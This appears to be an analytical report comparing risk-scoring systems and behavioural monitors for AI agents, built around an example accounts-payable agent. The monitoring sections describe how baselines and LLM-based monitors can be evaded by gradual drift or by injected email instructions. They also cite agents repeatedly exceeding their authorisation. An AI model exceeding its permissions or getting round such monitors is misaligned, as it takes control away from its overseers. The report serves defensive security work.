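Security teams already used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Lakera argues in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* that CVSS wasn't built for agents, because a flaw that looks moderate can become catastrophic once an agent acts on it. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, has tried to address this with the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version, 0.8, dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

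AIVSS scores one flaw in one agent, so an agent with five flaws gets five scores. The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score and then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- autonomy
- tools
- control by natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changes of identity
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

These ratings fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

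Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the invoice reader used by the accounts-payable agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, and someone has published a working exploit. The agent gets 1 each for autonomy and control by natural language, 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and identity, and 0 for each of the last two features. The ratings add up to 5, so the uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.4. With weak defences the score is 7.4, which is High. Partial defences bring it down to 6.2 and strong ones to 5.0, both Medium.

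The mitigation factor can keep a flaw from being rated Critical even if attackers are already using it. Critical starts at 9.0, and the score before mitigation can't exceed 10. The final score therefore can't exceed 8.3 with partial defences or 6.7 with strong ones, which have a factor of 0.67. A flaw can be Critical only if the assessor decides that the defences are weak or missing. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak defences until they can show otherwise, which helps. It also calls the 0.67 factor provisional, because the project's members agreed on it but have not yet tested it against real deployments.

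The uplift is useful for deciding what to fix. In OWASP's example, a flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. Most of that risk comes from the agent's freedom, so OWASP recommends limiting its autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on the patch. That seems sensible, since another small flaw in the same agent would get the same uplift.

OWASP also warns against treating the scores as precise measurements. They rank flaws, but going from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. Averaging the scores is therefore meaningless, and a team should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. The same caution applies to the other scoring systems here, although few come with this warning.

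KYA, an open-source scorer that rates whole agents, builds on version 0.5 of AIVSS. The influence of AIVSS elsewhere is less clear. Lakera argues for AIVSS but models its own ratings on the older Common Weakness Scoring System.

### How KYA adds up an agent's points

KYA (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026) is much easier to check than a commercial product because anyone can read its code and weights. Every agent starts with 5 points, and KYA adds more for about 20 factors. Each tool that can change something adds 4 points, and each tool reserved for administrators adds 8. An agent gets 30 points if nobody oversees it, 15 if a person only watches, 10 if oversight is mixed, and none if a person approves every action.

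KYA scores some factors by taking the highest value that applies and others by adding the values together. For data sensitivity, where personal data is worth 15 points and health records 30, an agent that handles both gets 30, because the health records are what make it dangerous. For technical powers, where running code is worth 20 points and command-line access 25, an agent with both gets 45, because each gives an attacker something extra. Each of these two factors is capped at 60 points, and most others have lower caps.

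KYA gives 10 points for an unknown source of input and 8 for a declared outside service. This is a good rule because it removes the incentive to leave a field blank.

Adding points can miss dangerous combinations, so KYA multiplies the sum when it finds one of ten listed patterns. An agent that can run code and also takes users' input gets a multiplier of 1.5, since an attacker might be able to get their own code to run. An agent that failed its security review but is running in production anyway gets 1.4. If several patterns apply, KYA multiplies them together, up to a limit of 2:

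Score = min(100, sum of points × min(2, product of multipliers))

An agent with both of those patterns would have a product of 2.1, which KYA cuts to 2. A multiplier can't be lower than 1, so a pattern can only raise the score. The result falls into one of four bands.

| Score | Band | What KYA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | Low | May run unattended in an isolated environment |
| 30–59 | Medium | Routine use with standard monitoring |
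| 60–84 | High | Extra review |
| 85–100 | Critical | Explicit approval before it runs |

KYA's published points give the accounts-payable agent the following total.

| Factor | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Every agent gets this | 5 |
| Tools that can write | Bank-detail editor and payment submission, 4 each | 8 |
| Human oversight | Nobody approves its actions | 30 |
| Access level | Write | 6 |
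| Data sensitivity | Personal data in suppliers' records | 15 |
| Technical powers | Sends data over the network | 10 |
| Provenance of the agent | Custom-built by the company | 5 |
| Model | A frontier provider's | 3 |
| Environment | Production | 15 |
| Supply chain | Invoice reader from a public repository | 5 |
| Input sources | Invoices emailed by outsiders | 15 |
| **Sum** | | **117** |

The agent also matches the pattern for an autonomous agent that writes to production systems, which has a multiplier of 1.3. This raises the score to 152, and the cap reduces it to 100.

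KYA lists no value for emailed invoices or for a tool from a public repository, so the table approximates them with the closest listed values, those for user uploads and marketplace components. Without those two rows, the sum would still be 97. Blast radius could add as many as 30 points, but the published schedules don't break that figure down. Evidence from audits and security tests would subtract some points.

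Critical is a fair label for this agent, but the score is much less useful for judging attempts to make the agent safer. Removing the permission to edit bank details would have prevented the diverted payment, but KYA counts this as removing one writing tool, worth 4 points. The sum falls from 117 to 113, and the score stays at 100. If a person approves every action instead, the agent loses the 30 points for missing oversight and presumably the multiplier too. The score falls to 87, which is still Critical. It takes both changes to bring the score down to 83, which is High.

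KYA lets a company deal with this by registering its own patterns. The company could, for example, add a multiplier of 1.2 for any agent that can both edit bank details and submit payments. With human approval in place, the accounts-payable agent would then score 100 with the editing permission and 83 without it. However, somebody in finance has to think of the combination first, because none of KYA's ten built-in patterns covers it.

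Human approval also has to involve actual review. An engineer can set an agent to require approval, but staff may click through every request, or most of the agent's work may bypass the approval step. KYA compares the oversight mode in the settings with the one the agent actually used. In one of Quadri's examples, an agent set to a mix of human and automatic decisions runs alone 90% of the time. A score based only on its settings would give it 10 points for oversight instead of 30.

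The cap also makes it hard to rank agents near the top. For example, an unsupervised agent that files meeting notes containing names and phone numbers in a shared folder gets 5 base points, 4 for one writing tool, 30 for the lack of oversight, 6 for write access, 15 for production and 15 for personal data. The total is 75, which the 1.3 multiplier raises to 97.5. This agent is also rated Critical, less than three points below one that can send the company's money to a stranger.

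If 500 of the company's 2,000 agents fit that description, reviewing them at half an hour each takes 250 hours. KYA lets customers make the rules stricter but not looser, so the company can't raise the threshold for Critical unless it edits the code, which is open. KYA also stores the points for every factor, so a better option is for an analyst to sort the Critical agents by their sums before the cap, or to look first at the ones that can move money.

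### Checking KYA against its own examples

To find out what the multipliers contribute, Quadri scored six example agents with and without them.

| Example agent | Sum | Multiplier | Final score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to production without oversight | 86 | 1.30 | 100 | Critical both times |
| Runs code and takes users' input, with oversight | 63 | 1.50 | 94 | High to Critical |
| Self-hosted model with personal data, with oversight | 64 | 1.20 | 77 | High both times |
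| Marketplace agent that delegates widely, with oversight | 57 | 1.20 | 68 | Medium to High |
| Autonomous coding agent | 100 | 1.95 | 100 | Critical both times |
| Harmless read-only agent, with oversight | 34 | 1.00 | 34 | Medium both times |

The multipliers moved two of the six agents to a higher band. The two most dangerous agents were already Critical, so their bands did not change. The multipliers therefore mainly affect agents in the middle of the range. Quadri draws the same conclusion and argues that band boundaries matter most there for deciding what to review.

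That is reasonable, but Quadri wrote all six examples, and nobody had independently decided which band each agent belonged in. The test shows that multipliers can change an agent's band, but not whether the new band is better. The harmless agent still scores 34, even though it only reads and a person oversees it, so a company may find that its Low band is nearly empty.

A longer example in the same paper describes a bank's Risk Review Agent, which examines loan applications and flags some for a human underwriter. Quadri gives the agent a score of 77, or High, and lists most of the points behind that score, but the figures are inconsistent.

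| Item | Points in the example | Points in KYA's table |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that can write | 6 | 4 |
| Administrators' tool | 12 | 8 |
| Financial data | 20 | No entry in the published schedule |
| No human oversight | 30 | 30 |
| Multiplier for an administrators' tool with financial data | 1.25 | Not among the ten patterns |

The points in the example add up to 68, or 85 after the 1.25 multiplier, which is Critical even without the 5 points every agent starts with. Using the table's values for the two tools and including those 5 points gives 67, or about 84 after the multiplier. Neither result matches the example's score of 77, which would need a sum of about 62. Credits for audit evidence could explain the difference, but the example mentions none. The 6 and 12 points the example gives the two tools are the table's values for write access and the ability to override decisions, so someone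 may have copied them from the wrong rows.

The paper makes a similar slip in a hospital example, where it calls an agent with 84 points Critical although that band starts at 85. These slips don't prove that the software calculates wrongly, and the multiplication in the six-agent test is correct. But KYA's default policy holds back Critical agents until someone approves them, so a company should calculate the scores for a few of its own agents by hand before it relies on KYA's scores.

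### A formula that puts impact first

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, approach the problem from banking, where rules already require an inventory of models ranked by importance. Their formula, published in July, has only three inputs:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool risk

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Tool risk is a weighted count of the agent's tools. Each tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, each that reads from an outside service adds 1, each that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and each that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. The count stops at 20, so R can't exceed 38. Agents with an R of 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the highest. Those with at least 15.2 are in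 Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

The weights and the limit keep a large number of low-risk tools from giving an agent a high score. In the simulated bank, a document indexer has 60 tools that only read internal data. If the formula added the indexer's weighted tools to impact times autonomy without a limit, the indexer would score 32, higher than the bank's agent for valuing collateral at 29. With the limit, the indexer scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

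However, the limit also applies to dangerous tools. Suppose an agent has four tools for sending wire transfers, which give it the maximum tool risk of 20. Its impact is 4 because each transfer is small, and its autonomy is 2 because a person can step in before an action goes through. Its score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20, or 12.8, which puts it in the lowest tier even though it can make irreversible payments in four ways.

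Narayanan and Nagaraj require Tier 1 agents to pass tests with malicious prompts before they run, but Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. If an agent that reads strangers' emails and sends money were placed in Tier 3, it could therefore skip the malicious-prompt tests, which are the most relevant to it.

The accounts-payable agent's result depends almost entirely on the values someone enters for impact and autonomy. Its five tools total 9.5: 0.5 each for reading mail and looking up suppliers, 1 for the invoice reader, 2.5 for editing bank details and 5 for submitting payments.

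| Impact | Autonomy | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 23.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 33.8 | 1 |

Since nobody approves the agent's payments, an autonomy score of 4 or 5 is more accurate than 2. The impact score is harder to settle. On the benchmarks, an agent that makes recommendations to an important decision-maker scores 5, and one that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10. Supplier payments could fall anywhere between the two. The business line's owner sets the impact score, which matters most, and the chief risk officer countersigns it. In the example company, the head of accounts payable would propose this score and also needs the agent to keep running.

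Removing the permission to edit bank details is the most useful change available, but it lowers R by only 1, whichever row applies. As with KYA, the reduction is small because the formula scores each tool separately, while the danger comes from having both tools.

The paper's summary also overstates one result, claiming a proof that having many tools can never lift an agent into a higher tier. The proof shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which isn't enough to reach Tier 2 without points from impact and autonomy. Tools can still move an agent up a tier. The simulated bank's collateral agent gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy, which would put it in Tier 3, but its tools raise its score to 15.8, which puts it in Tier 2.

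### When an agent works through other agents

An agent with few permissions may still be dangerous if it can ask a more powerful agent to act. KYA adds at most 25 points for this, once it has observed the other agents. In Quadri's bank, the agent that coordinates loan applications has no administrator tools, but it gets 8 extra points for passing work to the Risk Review Agent.

Narayanan and Nagaraj handle dependencies between agents separately from the tier. They map the agents as a network, and when one fails its safety tests, they block every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. When they made the trade-execution agent fail in a simulation of 17 agents, the method blocked the six that relied on its output and left the other ten running. This result follows from the rule's definition, and a real company would get it only if its list of dependencies was complete.

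Keeping an agent's tier separate from its status is still a good idea. The tier describes how much harm the agent could do, and the status describes whether the company can currently rely on the agent's inputs. A harmless report formatter may need to stop because an agent that feeds it has failed, but that doesn't make the formatter high-risk.

### The weights are a judgement

KYA and the banking formula can score the same agent differently because they give weight to different factors. In KYA, a lack of human oversight adds as many points as access to health records, and more than seven writing tools combined. Its data scale reaches 60 points for top-secret material, which is relevant to a defence contractor but not to an accounts-payable department. None of its published schedules gives points for the amount of money an agent can move. In the banking formula, impact multiplied by autonomy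 supplies up to 30 of the 38 points, so the business's own estimate of harm has the largest effect on the score.

A company that had tested its models could also justify quite different scores for them than KYA's. KYA gives 3 points for a frontier provider's model and 10 for one the company hosts itself, even though a company can check the files of a model it hosts. It gives every frontier model the same 3 points, although some resist prompt injection much better than others.

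Quadri acknowledges that the weights come from published guidance, in-house attack tests and expert judgement, and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. The paper calls that calibration the most important work still to do. Until then, a company that adopts a scorer also adopts its author's priorities, and should at least check that they resemble the company's own. One quick way is to choose ten agents whose order of danger the staff already agree on and see whether the scorer ranks them the same way.

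Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, show how much depends on the method even when the facts are the same. AgentRiskBOM, published in June, is a standard format for recording what an agent may do. It extends the bill of materials with fields for autonomy, tools, memory, approvals, credentials and logging. From these it calculates a score out of 100 with six inputs:

- how autonomous the agent is
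- the risk tier of its most dangerous tool
- how sensitive its data is
- how exposed it is to the outside
- whether it keeps memories between sessions
- how weak its governance is, for example because it lacks an approval step, a log or an emergency stop

Scoring an agent only by its most dangerous tool avoids the problem of the 60-tool indexer without needing a limit. Dutta and Moharir name the six inputs but not their weights, so a reader can't reproduce a score from the paper.

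Dutta and Moharir applied the format to 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants such as Aider and OpenHands. The average score was 53.5. Only AutoGPT, with 71.0, reached the High band, and no agent was Critical or Low. But they also plotted the agents by autonomy and by their most dangerous tool, and seven of the 13 were in the corner they call high-risk, with autonomy of at least level 3 and a tool in at least tier 4. A team that reviewed this corner instead of the High band would have seven agents to review rather than one.

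This is probably because the score blends six inputs, so an agent with powerful tools and a lot of autonomy can score lower if it has no sensitive data or lasting memory. That may be correct for an agent on a developer's laptop, but it is riskier for a company's agents, which can be connected to a new data source in minutes. The corner is cruder but easier to explain, and Dutta and Moharir present it as a guide to what to review first, not a verdict on safety. They also say that human reviewers need to calibrate the bands, partly because a second scorer they built often produced a different label.

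Some of their other results are true almost by design. For example, they report that AgentRiskBOM makes 100% of the relevant risk categories visible, against 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials, but they chose the categories and designed the fields to match. Their logging result is more informative. They scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from each agent's records, and coding agents scored highest, with an average of only 34.6 out of 100.

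### Reviewing changes as well as scores

A company can also use a record of an agent's permissions to compare versions. Dutta and Moharir tested this by making 33 random changes to their 13 records, such as adding a tool, increasing autonomy, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their software found all 33 and identified each type correctly. The result is limited because every change was to a field that the software compares, and Dutta and Moharir say the test doesn't measure whether the software can discover unknown weaknesses. But a simple comparison is enough for finding changes between versions.

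Suppose the accounts-payable agent could originally only submit payments, and an engineer later added the bank-detail editor to save the finance team typing. KYA's score would have been 100 before and after, so an analyst watching the scores would have missed the change. Comparing the two versions would have shown that an agent that already sends money had gained a new tool with write access, and a reviewer could have asked whether the agent's job required that tool.

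KYA can also detect such edits by comparing hashes of 18 fields, including the agent's instructions, model, tools and oversight mode. Both methods compare only what the company has declared, so neither would detect an unannounced change by a tool's operator or a model's provider.

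## Scoring what an agent and its users do

The diverted payment required no change to the accounts-payable agent's settings, so a score based on those settings would have been the same before and after the fraud. Monitoring software has to analyze what the agent did to detect the fraud.

### Forbidden acts and unusual acts

Software can score behaviour in two ways. One is to apply fixed rules against things that should never happen, such as a payment to a bank account that the same agent changed less than a day earlier. The other is to raise an agent's score when its activity departs from its baseline.

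Practitioners differ on whether to rely on rules or on detecting unusual behaviour. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security consultancy Optiv favours rules. He says that if an agent tries to leave its defined scope, the company should block it or ask someone to decide. Jon Baker of AttackIQ, which sells security testing, would look for behaviour outside the norm. He also warns that an attacker working through an agent may look much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits.

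A rule works from the first minute and its alerts are easy to explain, but somebody has to think of it first. A baseline can catch behaviour nobody thought of, but it treats whatever the agent did during the learning period as normal. This is a serious weakness, because agents tend to overstep in the same way each time. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated its tasks four times. With most models, an agent that exceeded its authorisation on a task at least once did so in about 83–86% of the runs of that task. If the accounts-payable agent opens a payroll file whenever an invoice mentions an employee, it will do so throughout the learning period, and the baseline will treat this as normal. A rule against opening payroll files would catch it the first time.

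Some acts can get past both methods. One is the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, which is wrong only because nobody gave the agent that task. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some behaviour is anomalous only given the task or the company's policy. It describes monitors that give a language model a fuller record of the run and ask it to judge the agent's behaviour. However, such a monitor may read the same malicious email that hijacked the agent, so an attacker can try to fool both the agent and the monitor.

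### Learning, comparing and updating a baseline

Suppose the software counts the accounts-payable agent's payments for 14 working days. The average is 40 a day, with a standard deviation of 5, so most days fall between 35 and 45. The company sets the alert threshold at three standard deviations above the average, or 55 payments.

The number of payments is the wrong thing to measure, even though the baseline is accurate. The 130 ordinary payments at quarter-end are 18 standard deviations above the average, so they trigger a false positive. On the day of the fraud, the agent submits 41 payments, including one to the attacker. This total is 0.2 standard deviations above the average, so it triggers no alert.

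The age of the receiving bank account would be a better measure. If only 3 of the 560 payments in the learning period went to accounts changed within the previous day, a payment to an account that is eleven minutes old is unusual. Alerting on every such payment would produce about one harmless alert a week, which is few enough for the company to review. But someone in finance has to know that the age of the account matters, so choosing what to measure takes some of the same foresight as writing a rule.

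An agent's risk score also depends on what its behaviour is compared with. Working at three in the morning is unusual for an accounts clerk but not for an agent. Splunk's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* warns that judging agents by human standards risks a flood of false positives, while treating them as ordinary automation risks missing anomalies.

A baseline also has to be updated as the business changes, but an update can make unusual activity harder to detect. Many systems use a moving window, in which each new day replaces the oldest one. If the quarter-end day enters the accounts-payable agent's 14-day window, the average rises from 40 to about 46 and the standard deviation from 5 to about 24, which raises the threshold from 55 payments to about 117. For the next 14 working days, the agent could submit more than twice its usual number of payments without an alert. Using the median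 instead of the average would help, because one extreme day barely changes it.

A patient attacker can also move the baseline gradually. If the agent submits one more payment each day, a typical day's count is about 7.5 above the average of the previous 14 days. The steady rise also widens the standard deviation to about 6.4, so the count is only 1.2 standard deviations above that average. After 60 days the agent submits 100 payments a day, and only an unusually busy day would have set off an alert. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls this problem baseline normalisation, and notes that many automated programs run quietly and steadily by design, so there is no sharp deviation to detect. A fixed limit, such as 70 payments a day, would stop the gradual rise, though someone would have to lift it at the end of each quarter.

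### When the baseline is missing or out of date

Exabeam's learning period is usually 14 days, but it ranges from none to 28 days depending on the rule. The company typically gets fewer detections for those two weeks, when the agent's settings are least tested, though Exabeam describes the wait as a calibration phase rather than a limitation of the model. Even 28 days wouldn't cover a quarter-end, so the accounts-payable agent's first busy day would still look abnormal.

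For agents that last only hours, the software can learn from earlier runs of the same template, but only if those runs are alike. Exabeam notes that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions.

Checking the order of tool calls may work better here than counting them. *TraceAegis* (2025) proposes a detector that classifies a whole run as normal or abnormal from the tools an agent called, their inputs and outputs, and their order. A company can collect all of this at a gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. In a normal run, the accounts-payable agent might open the email, read the invoice, look up the supplier and make the payment. In the fraudulent run, it also edited bank details just before the payment. That difference is visible even on a day with 41 payments, provided that the gateway records calls to every tool.

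A model update can make even a mature baseline misleading. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a monitor that compares an agent's recorded reasoning with a stored set of approved runs, which they call the Golden Path. After an update, the agent may express the same reasoning differently. The monitor could then raise false alarms or, worse, appear to be working when its comparison is no longer valid. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard the baseline, test the agent again and build a new baseline, with no exceptions for agents in their two highest tiers. For the accounts-payable agent, this would stop payments to suppliers until the tests were finished. If the provider keeps the old version available, the company could keep using it while testing the new one and avoid the interruption.

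That plan depends on knowing when the model changes. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. This is weak evidence of an unannounced change, because the same model can write different code on two attempts. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports two sets of eight runs, using the same protocol and a single dated version of GPT-4o. The May 2026 runs showed a strong effect, averaging 1.18 on the study's scale, while the June runs all gave exactly zero. The study concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. Chance is very unlikely, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is one case.

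A company can check for such changes by replaying saved requests. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure:

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

Suppose finance IT replays 200 old invoices, and the agent's choice between paying, holding and escalating changes for 12 of them. D is then 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. D doesn't measure whether the new version is better or worse, but a reviewer can look at the 12 invoices that changed. Replaying the invoices twice on the old version would show how much of the 6% is ordinary variation.

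*RADE* also points out that D doesn't measure changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions pay an invoice but the new one pays the wrong account, D doesn't change, so the replay has to compare amounts and account numbers too.

### Microsoft Entra's six detections

Microsoft Entra learns a baseline for each agent that uses its agent identity system and marks an agent as risky when it detects suspicious activity. Microsoft lists six detections, which use different kinds of evidence.

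| Detection | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | Misuse of a system the agent uses every day |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Many harmful actions after one sign-in, or a slow attack |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for | Anything the agent has permission to do |
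| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra considers risky | A compromised user whom Entra hasn't flagged, or an agent with no user |
| Threat intelligence | Activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | New attacks, and fraud that looks like ordinary business |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | Everything people haven't already found |

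An agent with too many permissions is rarely denied access, so it triggers the failed-access detection less often than a properly restricted agent would. Few detections may therefore mean either that the agent is well behaved or that its permissions are too broad.

The sixth detection only records a decision that a person has already made, but it is still useful because it raises the agent's risk level to High and leaves a record for other tools.

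None of the six would likely catch the diverted payment. Entra could record the agent's sign-in to its mailbox, but the agent signs in there every day. The other steps use an API key and a service account, so they happen outside the agent's Entra identity. Even if the agent used that identity everywhere, it would sign in to familiar systems at its usual rate with valid permissions. Entra's detections are better suited to catching a stolen token, which an attacker might try on many unfamiliar systems.

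They are also slow. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described all six as offline, meaning Entra calculates them after the sign-in. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. After two days, it may be too late to recall a payment. AdminDroid, which sells administration tools for Microsoft 365, advertises a way to block high-risk agents "in real time", but the block can only happen after the risk is detected. According to AdminDroid, the report of risky agents was still labelled a preview in August.

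For user accounts, Microsoft defines Entra's Low, Medium and High levels by its confidence that someone has compromised the account, and AdminDroid describes the levels for agents in much the same way. They don't mean the same thing as the levels that Lakera or KYA gives an agent's settings. A meeting-notes agent with a stolen token could be rated High and the accounts-payable agent Low after a small deviation, even though the accounts-payable agent could lose far more money. The levels suit hijacked agents even less well, because a hijacked agent's credentials may still be secure.

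Any detection that relies on a baseline can flag a legitimate agent as risky. The accounts-payable agent, for example, could sign in more often than usual at the end of the quarter while doing legitimate work. Microsoft states in a deployment guide that blocking risky agents leaves legitimate ones unaffected, which is too strong for this kind of detection.

### What users' behaviour adds

For an assistant such as ChatGPT, most of the available evidence concerns the person using it. Exabeam looks for an abnormal number of requests from one user or from the whole organisation. It measures token use separately, which makes sense because one prompt with a long contract attached can use more tokens than a hundred short questions. In its example of a stolen ChatGPT account, requests and token use both rise sharply as the attacker works through the documents the owner had uploaded.

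Exabeam also looks for repeated guardrail violations, meaning prompts or answers that an AI platform's safety filters have blocked. One violation may be a clumsy question, but twenty in an hour suggest that someone is testing the filters. That person could be a member of the security team whom the company asked to test them.

First-time events are weaker evidence. Exabeam's detections include a user's first successful use of an agent's tool, first creation or sharing of an agent, and first attempt to run a script through an AI system. These details help in an investigation, but they are common while a company is adopting agents. If 3,000 employees each try five new tools in a year of 250 working days, they will produce an average of 60 first uses a day, three times the invented company's alert budget. Exabeam says that individual detections of this kind are typically low-confidence and become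 meaningful only in combination.

A harmless agent can look risky because of its user. For example, a support agent may act with the permissions of whoever signs in. If an attacker steals one employee's password and Entra flags that employee, the agent's next sign-in on the employee's behalf counts toward the agent's risk too. The agent may be working normally, and stopping it would cut off everyone else who uses it. The company should secure the employee's account first, then check what the agent did for that account.

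The reverse can happen when an employee asks an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions. The employee sends one ordinary prompt, uses a normal number of tokens and breaks no rule. If the agent then sends files to an attacker, only its own actions will show the problem.

Software needs to count events both by user and by agent, because using only one count can miss a risky agent or user. Suppose an alert fires when a user or agent shares ten files outside the company in a day. If an agent wrongly shares one file for each of its 200 users, it adds only one to each user's count but 200 to its own. If an employee shares six files through each of five agents, the employee's count is 30, but no agent's count exceeds six.

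No employee prompts the accounts-payable agent, so the user signals mostly don't apply. Its input comes from suppliers and strangers by email. A rise in malicious emails would show that attackers are interested in the agent, but not that any had succeeded.

### Purview's insider-risk signals

Microsoft's data protection software, Purview, adapts its system for detecting risky employees to cover agents too. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* describes a separate policy for each. One detects employees who put sensitive information into AI tools or visit AI sites. The other detects agents that receive risky prompts, produce sensitive responses, open sensitive SharePoint files or share content outside the company.

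Purview starts scoring only after a trigger event. For agents, Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* lists data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, as one such event. Purview then scores the agent's activity against the indicators that the company using it has selected. This avoids scoring everything all the time, but an agent that never sets off a trigger gets no score.

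The number of events in a day affects the result. In an example for SharePoint activity, Microsoft sets three thresholds:

| Events in a day after the trigger | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | Little effect on the score, and usually no alert |
| 10–19 | Low-severity alert |
| 20–29 | Medium-severity alert |
| 30 or more | High-severity alert |

A company can set its own thresholds or, for some indicators, let Purview look for activity above a user's normal level. Purview can also compare the data a user has sent out over 30 days with what colleagues with similar jobs or access have sent. It raises the scores of users with earlier policy violations, senior staff, and others who handle a lot of sensitive material. Microsoft's guidance describes these comparisons for people. Job titles and reporting lines may identify an accounts clerk's peers, but it is less clear what would count as a peer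 of an accounts-payable agent.

None of the agent signals covers a change to a supplier's bank details. Purview can import events from other systems as custom indicators, but Microsoft describes using them in policies on data theft and data leaks, and the fraud involves neither. Purview is better suited to catching the meeting-notes agent that sends forty files to a stranger.

Companies also need to check which agents Purview covers. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* says a policy applies automatically to all agents hosted on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two of its platforms for building agents. Under the guidance on agent-specific controls, companies must explicitly add agent instances to policies, because agents don't inherit coverage from broader ones. These rules probably apply to different agents, with the automatic policy covering the two platforms and companies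 adding all others by hand. In November 2025, Microsoft listed third-party agents in its inventory but gave risk levels only to agents from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and Foundry.

Microsoft (2026) planned to make insider-risk management for agents generally available between mid-June and the end of July to customers with Agent 365 or the Microsoft 365 E7 licence. A custom-built accounts-payable agent could appear in such a customer's inventory without a risk level, and an analyst might misread the missing level as low risk.

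### Whether Exabeam profiles agents or actions

Exabeam's description of its product has changed during 2026. Exabeam introduced its first detections designed for agent activity in a release on January 6. A feature brief dated February 11 describes five models for detecting risky actions, such as guardrail violations and first-time acts, "instead of profiling individual agents". According to the brief, agent detections appear in existing user timelines, not in a separate view of each agent.

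By April, Exabeam (2026) was advertising behaviour profiles and baselines for people and agents, with five times more analytical coverage. A later release doubled AI-focused detections to 90, according to KBI.Media's *Exabeam Expands Behavior Intelligence to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*. Neither number measures how many detections use an individual agent's history or how often the detections are right.

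According to its white paper dated July 6, 2026, Exabeam builds a baseline for an agent that works under one user identity. For other agents, it looks for unusual or risky activity on each user, key or service account. Exabeam says agents are not yet a formal entity type in all environments, and that it is still evaluating how to make them one. It therefore profiles some of a customer's agents individually, but not all of them.

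The accounts-payable agent, which has a mailbox, a key and a service account, is in the harder group. In February, Exabeam argued that its software could follow an agent's sequence of steps, while other products examined single events. But for agents with several credentials, the July white paper lists some detections of this kind as future work. Its example is a coding agent that approves a change without first analysing the code. The equivalent for the accounts-payable agent would be making a payment without checking the invoice. A buyer with similar agents should ask to see this kind of detection demonstrated on one of them.

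### KYA's runtime score

KYA, the open-source scorer, mostly counts forbidden acts. It looks for six kinds of misbehaviour:

- calls to tools that the user's role doesn't allow
- attempts to use tools outside the agent's approved list
- actions that a policy check blocks
- attempts to reach another customer's data
- leaks of data the agent shouldn't reveal
- policy violations, including successful prompt injections

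Quadri calculates a runtime score from these counts, normally over 24 hours:

Runtime score = min(50, sum of w × log2(1 + c))

Here c is the number of events of one kind and w is the weight of that kind. The logarithm keeps a very busy agent from reaching the limit through volume alone. One event adds w, three add 2w and seven add 3w, so each additional w takes more events than the last.

Quadri says the formula gives a higher score to a mix of different incidents than to repeats of the same one. In the paper's example, an agent with one attempt to use an unapproved tool and one leak of personal data should look more suspicious than an agent with ten attempts to use unapproved tools. But with equal weights, the formula scores the second agent higher.

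| Events in 24 hours | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|
| One event each of two kinds | 2w |
| Three events of one kind | 2w |
| Ten events of one kind | 3.46w |
| Five events each of two kinds | 5.17w |

Variety raises the score when the number of events is the same, as the last two rows show. But three events of one kind score as high as two events of different kinds.

For the example to hold, the leak would need a weight more than 2.46 times that of the tool attempt. KYA has a separate trust score, which starts at 50 and loses 3 points for an unapproved tool attempt and 10 for a data leak. If the runtime score used those deductions as weights, the agent with one event of each kind would score 13 and the agent with ten tool attempts would score 10.4. That order would come from the leak's higher weight rather than the variety of events, since ten leaks alone would score 34.6.

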